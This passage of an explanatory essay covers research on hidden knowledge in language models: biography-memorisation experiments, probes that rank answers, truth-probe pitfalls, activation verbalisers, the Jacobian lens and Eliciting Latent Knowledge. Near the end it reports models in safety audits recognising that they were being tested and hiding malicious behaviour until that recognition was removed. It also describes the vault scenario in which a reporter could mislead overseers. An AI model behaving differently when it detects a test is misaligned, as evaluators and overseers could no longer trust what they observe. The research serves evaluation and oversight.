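With one biography per person, the models memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning, however, they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. They did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. Larger models and 1,350 passes through the biographies didn't solve the problem, but varying the text while keeping the facts the same did.

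| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7 |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4 |
| One wording, in five shuffled orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, in the fixed order | 41 |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6 |

Allen-Zhu and Li found a possible explanation by using nearly linear probes on the model's last layer, at several points in a biography, to predict facts that the text had not yet stated. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the probe identified the employer about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. When the model had been trained on five biographies per person, with different wording and shuffled sentences, the probe could predict all six facts almost perfectly right after the person's name. The first model had apparently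 tied the employer to the sentences before it, which are missing from a question that gives only the person's name.

Someone could presumably still get the employer out of the first model by typing the opening words of the biography and reading the fifth sentence of what the model recites. The model can recite the fact but can't use it to answer a question, much as people who can spell "dreamt" may be unable to think of a word ending in "mt".

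The timing of the questions also mattered. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li report a similar main result with 20 million invented people and a model of a billion parameters, and say that Jiang and colleagues later confirmed it for a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a sequel about capacity, estimates that models can store at most 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold up to 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. But the biography experiments show that the capacity to store a fact doesn't guarantee that a question will retrieve it.

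### Measuring hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that ordinary models hold but don't express. They define knowledge by the ability to rank answers. Let S be a function that uses the model to score a proposed answer. For a question with a set A of correct answers and a set B of plausible wrong ones, the model's knowledge relative to S is the share of pairs that S puts in the right order:

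K(S) = (number of pairs with S(a) > S(b)) / (|A| × |B|),

where a comes from A and b from B. A perfect score is 1. The full definition also averages over different phrasings of the question, but the study used one phrasing to save computation.

An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score has a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

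The researchers tried three external scores. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer, and the second adjusts this probability for the answer's length. For the third, called P(True), they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct and recorded the probability of a yes. Their internal score is the output of a linear probe on the model's activations after it has processed the question and the answer.

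For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
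| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight, although Gemma would most likely have said "BMW" and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

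In the full study, the researchers asked each of three models roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and had another language model mark them. For 64% of questions, the recorded answer was not among the samples, so they added it. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, filtered so that it couldn't learn the test facts from them.

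The probe had a higher average K than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and topic. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama-3-8B to 57% higher for Gemma. Llama's gap was small because P(True) did well, so Llama could identify many correct answers that it was unlikely to produce. For 7.2% of questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the recorded answer had a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate.

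The study gives better evidence that a gap exists for these particular scores than of its true size. The definition compares the internal score with the best of all possible external scores, but the researchers could test only three. A better way of asking might shrink the gap by raising the external score, and a better probe might widen it. The probe was also trained on labelled examples, while the external scores used none. Training on other questions can't have given the probe the name of the company that makes the Volvo B58, but it may have helped it extract information already in the activations.

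### When a truth probe finds something else

A probe can separate true statements from false ones by detecting another property that usually goes with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, made this criticism of two early methods. One method trained a classifier on statements labelled true or false, but the classifier didn't reliably generalise to simple negations. For example, a probe that only detects that "Paris" and "France" belong together would classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

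The other method, from Burns and colleagues, doesn't need labels. It looks for a readout that gives a statement probability p and its negation probability p′, and that minimises

(p − (1 − p′))² + min(p, p′)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if one of them is 0. A perfect truth detector would meet both conditions. A readout that detects what most people believe would also meet them, as long as most people believe exactly one statement in each pair. Both readouts would have a loss of zero, so the method provides no basis for choosing the truth detector over the other.

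Even with labels, the choice of examples can teach a probe the wrong property. Gekhman and colleagues point out that if experimenters invent the false answers, the model may assign them low probability, and the probe can succeed by measuring that probability. If the experimenters label the model's own answers instead, the correct ones come mostly from questions whose answers the model knows, and the wrong ones from questions whose answers it doesn't. The probe may then learn to tell these two kinds of question apart without learning to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

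To avoid this, they trained their probe on questions that the model had answered correctly and paired each correct answer with a wrong one from the same model. They also tested it by comparing answers to the same question, where a general sense that the topic is familiar doesn't help. They didn't check whether the other training methods would have failed.

The probe could still have used likelihood as a shortcut, because the correct answers in its training data were the model's first choices and the wrong ones came from more random sampling. The extreme cases count against this explanation, because a probe that measured only likelihood would have ranked answers that never came up in 1,000 samples near the bottom, and this probe ranked them at the top.

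### Detecting an error without reporting it

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether a probe for errors generalises to kinds of error it hasn't seen. They gave five Qwen and Llama variants multi-step arithmetic problems. In some problems, they secretly replaced the model's earlier working with a wrong result, for instance by adding one or multiplying by ten. They then used a linear probe on the activations to detect whether the working contained an error.

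At the best layer, the probe's AUC was above 0.98 for every variant, while the best signal from the models' output probabilities reached only 0.69. When the researchers kept all versions of a problem out of the training data, the result changed by at most 0.003. When they left out one of the five error types, the AUC on that type was still above 0.91 in every case.

The models didn't mention the errors. The four that answered without extended reasoning never expressed doubt in 258 attempts each. When asked for a confidence score, the models gave almost only extreme values, and they were wrong about as often when they reported high confidence as when they reported low confidence. But they were asked how confident they were, not whether an earlier step was wrong, so they may have been able to report the errors even though they didn't volunteer them.

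The probe may also have detected something simpler than the model's knowledge of an error. Its AUC rose from 0.5 to about 0.9 after a single layer, which seems too early for the model to have checked several steps of arithmetic. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the altered number can change surface features such as length, units and size. Testing on unseen types of error makes it unlikely that the probe relies on a separate cue for each type, but it could still rely on a cue common to all of them.

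The researchers emphasise that the same probe couldn't predict which errors would lead to a wrong final answer (AUC 0.47 to 0.53), but these figures are too imprecise to rule out a moderately useful predictor. The reported accuracies are consistent with 86 problems per condition, of which the models solved at most 31% without an inserted error. At most about 27 correct answers could therefore become wrong, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.07 or more.

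The claim is only that the error is decodable, not that the models use this information. When a model redid the faulty step, the probe detected far fewer errors, but accuracy didn't improve in proportion. However, accuracy had little room to improve, because the errors had lowered it by only 4 to 8 points.

### A reader with knowledge of its own

A readout can be a language model. In activation verbalisation, an experimenter feeds a target model's activations into a second model, the verbaliser, and asks it a question about them. If the target model has read a sentence about the United States, the experimenter might ask the verbaliser for the country's currency. The verbaliser probably learned the currency in its own training, so a correct answer may not show that the activations encode it.

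*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared two verbalisation methods with an ordinary language model that received only the original text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better method, LIT, and the text-only model both answered 64% of questions correctly on average. With Ministral, LIT scored 61% and the text-only model 68%. A test like this can't show that a verbalisation method extracted any information from the activations beyond what was in the text.

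They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama, which did better than LIT on four of the six kinds of question. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

To solve this problem, Li and colleagues gave target models knowledge that the verbaliser lacked by training them on biographies of fictional people. When the names suggested the attributes, for example by sounding typical of a country, LIT identified the country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% after the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target model on them. The verbaliser's answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the new target had learned, so it was apparently guessing from the names.

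In a third version, both the people and their attributes were invented. Both methods scored zero on every question, although separate tests confirmed that the target had learned the facts. The researchers then trained the verbaliser on an invented world and used it to read the activations of a target that had not been trained on that world. LIT answered between 12% and 45% of questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But none can be a report of facts the target had learned, because it had learned none of them.

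The verbaliser doesn't meet the requirement Aaronson drew from complexity theory, that a translation should be too weak to solve the problem on its own. A control task can detect a probe that memorises its training labels, but not a verbaliser that learned the answers before the experiment began.

### The model as its own reader

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* identifies which words an activation would make the model itself more likely to say, instead of relying on an outside reader. Anthropic introduced the research to general readers in *A global workspace in language models* on 6 July 2026.

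The method follows a small change in an activation h at layer ℓ through to the model's last layer. For small changes the effect is approximately linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, can describe it. The researchers average this matrix over positions in about a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ].

Multiplying h by J_ℓ and applying the model's own output layer gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest scores go to the tokens that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. This readout is the Jacobian lens. It is linear apart from a rescaling step, and it isn't trained on labelled examples, so it can't learn a task from them.

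To test the lens, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They represented each concept as a vector, the average activation it produced, and split this vector into a lens part, which a few lens directions could express, and a remainder. The lens part contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but replacing it with another concept's lens part brought that concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

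Part of this result follows from the definition, since the lens picks out directions that influence what the model says. Unspoken steps in reasoning are a better test. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 90 similar prompts, swapping the part of the hidden step that the lens picks out produced the predicted answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the rest.

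The lens also showed that a model can use information without being ready to report it. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, the model has to keep track of how many characters fit on a line. During this task, no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap that would have turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line in the same passage, numbers appeared. The model answered 46, and with the swap it answered 65. They found this pattern across eleven passages.

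The model could use the count to break lines all along, but the count became available for speech only when the model was asked a question. The lens therefore doesn't show that the model couldn't say how long the line was. The lens can also miss concepts that the model could report, because each of its directions corresponds to a single token and many concepts need several. The researchers describe it as approximate and incomplete.

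### Does Gemma know who makes the Volvo B58?

The definitions lead to different conclusions about Gemma's answers about the bus. Mutual information can't be usefully applied to the manufacturer itself, because a fixed fact has no uncertainty to reduce. It can be applied to whether a proposed answer is correct when questions and answers vary. The question and answer together determine correctness, and Gemma's state almost certainly identifies both, so the state contains all the information about correctness. The same would be true if Gemma had random weights.

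V-information for linear readouts is an average over many questions, but its pointwise version can be computed for each candidate answer. The probe's training data contained equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so a readout without access to the activations would give each label a probability of 50%. If the probe is about as good as a linear readout can be, the activations provide 1 + log₂ 0.976 = 0.96 bits about the fact that "BMW" is wrong. They provide 1 + log₂ 0.465 = −0.10 bits about the fact that "Volvo Buses" is correct, and −2.6 bits for "Volvo", which is also correct. The probe gave both correct answers less than a 50% probability of being correct, and as a yes-or-no classifier it would have rejected all six candidates.

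The same probe shows perfect knowledge when measured by K, which depends only on the order of the scores. "Volvo" scores 0.080 and "BMW Group" scores 0.065, and this small difference counts as much as a large one. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge for a set of facts rather than a single question, but on this question the internal score of 8/8 is higher than the best external score of 5/8.

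These scores don't show whether Gemma uses the information. Testing that would take an intervention. Under the definition in Hewitt's thesis, Gemma would count as knowing the answer if its activations make the answer easier to predict than the text alone does. Elga and Rayo would specify the task for which the information is available. It is fully available to a probe that ranks proposed answers, partly available to Gemma when it checks them, and hardly available when Gemma has to produce one. If knowing requires Gemma to reach the answer by itself, then it doesn't know who makes the bus, at least when asked this way. People can accept every number in the table and still disagree with that conclusion because they mean different things by "know".

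### What an evaluator can conclude

If a model fails to answer questions about making a dangerous substance, an evaluator can't conclude that it hasn't learned how. The models that had memorised single biographies failed almost all of their questions, and a verbaliser scored zero on facts that its target had learned. Gekhman and colleagues warn that knowledge a model doesn't express could surface unexpectedly later. Evaluators can reduce this risk by rewording questions, asking the model to judge proposed answers, training probes and fine-tuning a copy. Each failure to find the knowledge makes it more likely that the model lacks it, but only in forms that similar methods could extract.

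A success with a powerful readout can also mislead, because the knowledge may come from the readout itself. The evaluator should give the same readout only the text, and then the activations of a model that never learned the fact. If it still answers correctly, its success is little evidence about what the model under test knows. A linear probe needs a similar check, although it has much less knowledge of its own to add. Li and colleagues suggest collecting questions that the target and the verbaliser answer differently, and testing whether the target's activations change the verbaliser's answer.

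Readouts can still give useful leads. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes safety audits in which words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens while a model was being tested. Removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. An evaluator who read only the model's answers could have missed that it had recognised the test.

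These checks work because somebody knows the right answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked what to do when nobody does. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might steal the diamond and tamper with a camera so the picture looks normal. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but a person watching the screen would think it was safe.

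The owners could train a reporter, a readout that answers questions about the vault from the system's internal state, using cases where they know the answer themselves. A direct translator, which reports what the system has computed about the diamond, would do well in this training. So would a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the camera pictures and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answer in every case that people can judge correctly. They differ only when the pictures deceive people, and the owners have no correct labels for training or testing in those cases.

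The human simulator, like the verbaliser that guesses from a name, gives a plausible answer from the visible evidence instead of reporting what the system knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered penalising the reporter for complexity or computing time, but found that neither penalty is guaranteed to work, though restricting probes to simple or fast readouts often helps. If the system thinks about the world very differently from people, translating its state could take more computation than predicting what a person would believe.

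Held-out tests don't remove the difficulty, because people have to label those examples too. Goel and colleagues could test their probe on a new type of error because they had inserted every error themselves. Li and colleagues could catch a verbaliser answering from its own knowledge because they had chosen which facts the target would learn. The owners of the vault have no known answers to test against in the cases they can't check, which is where they need the reporter most.
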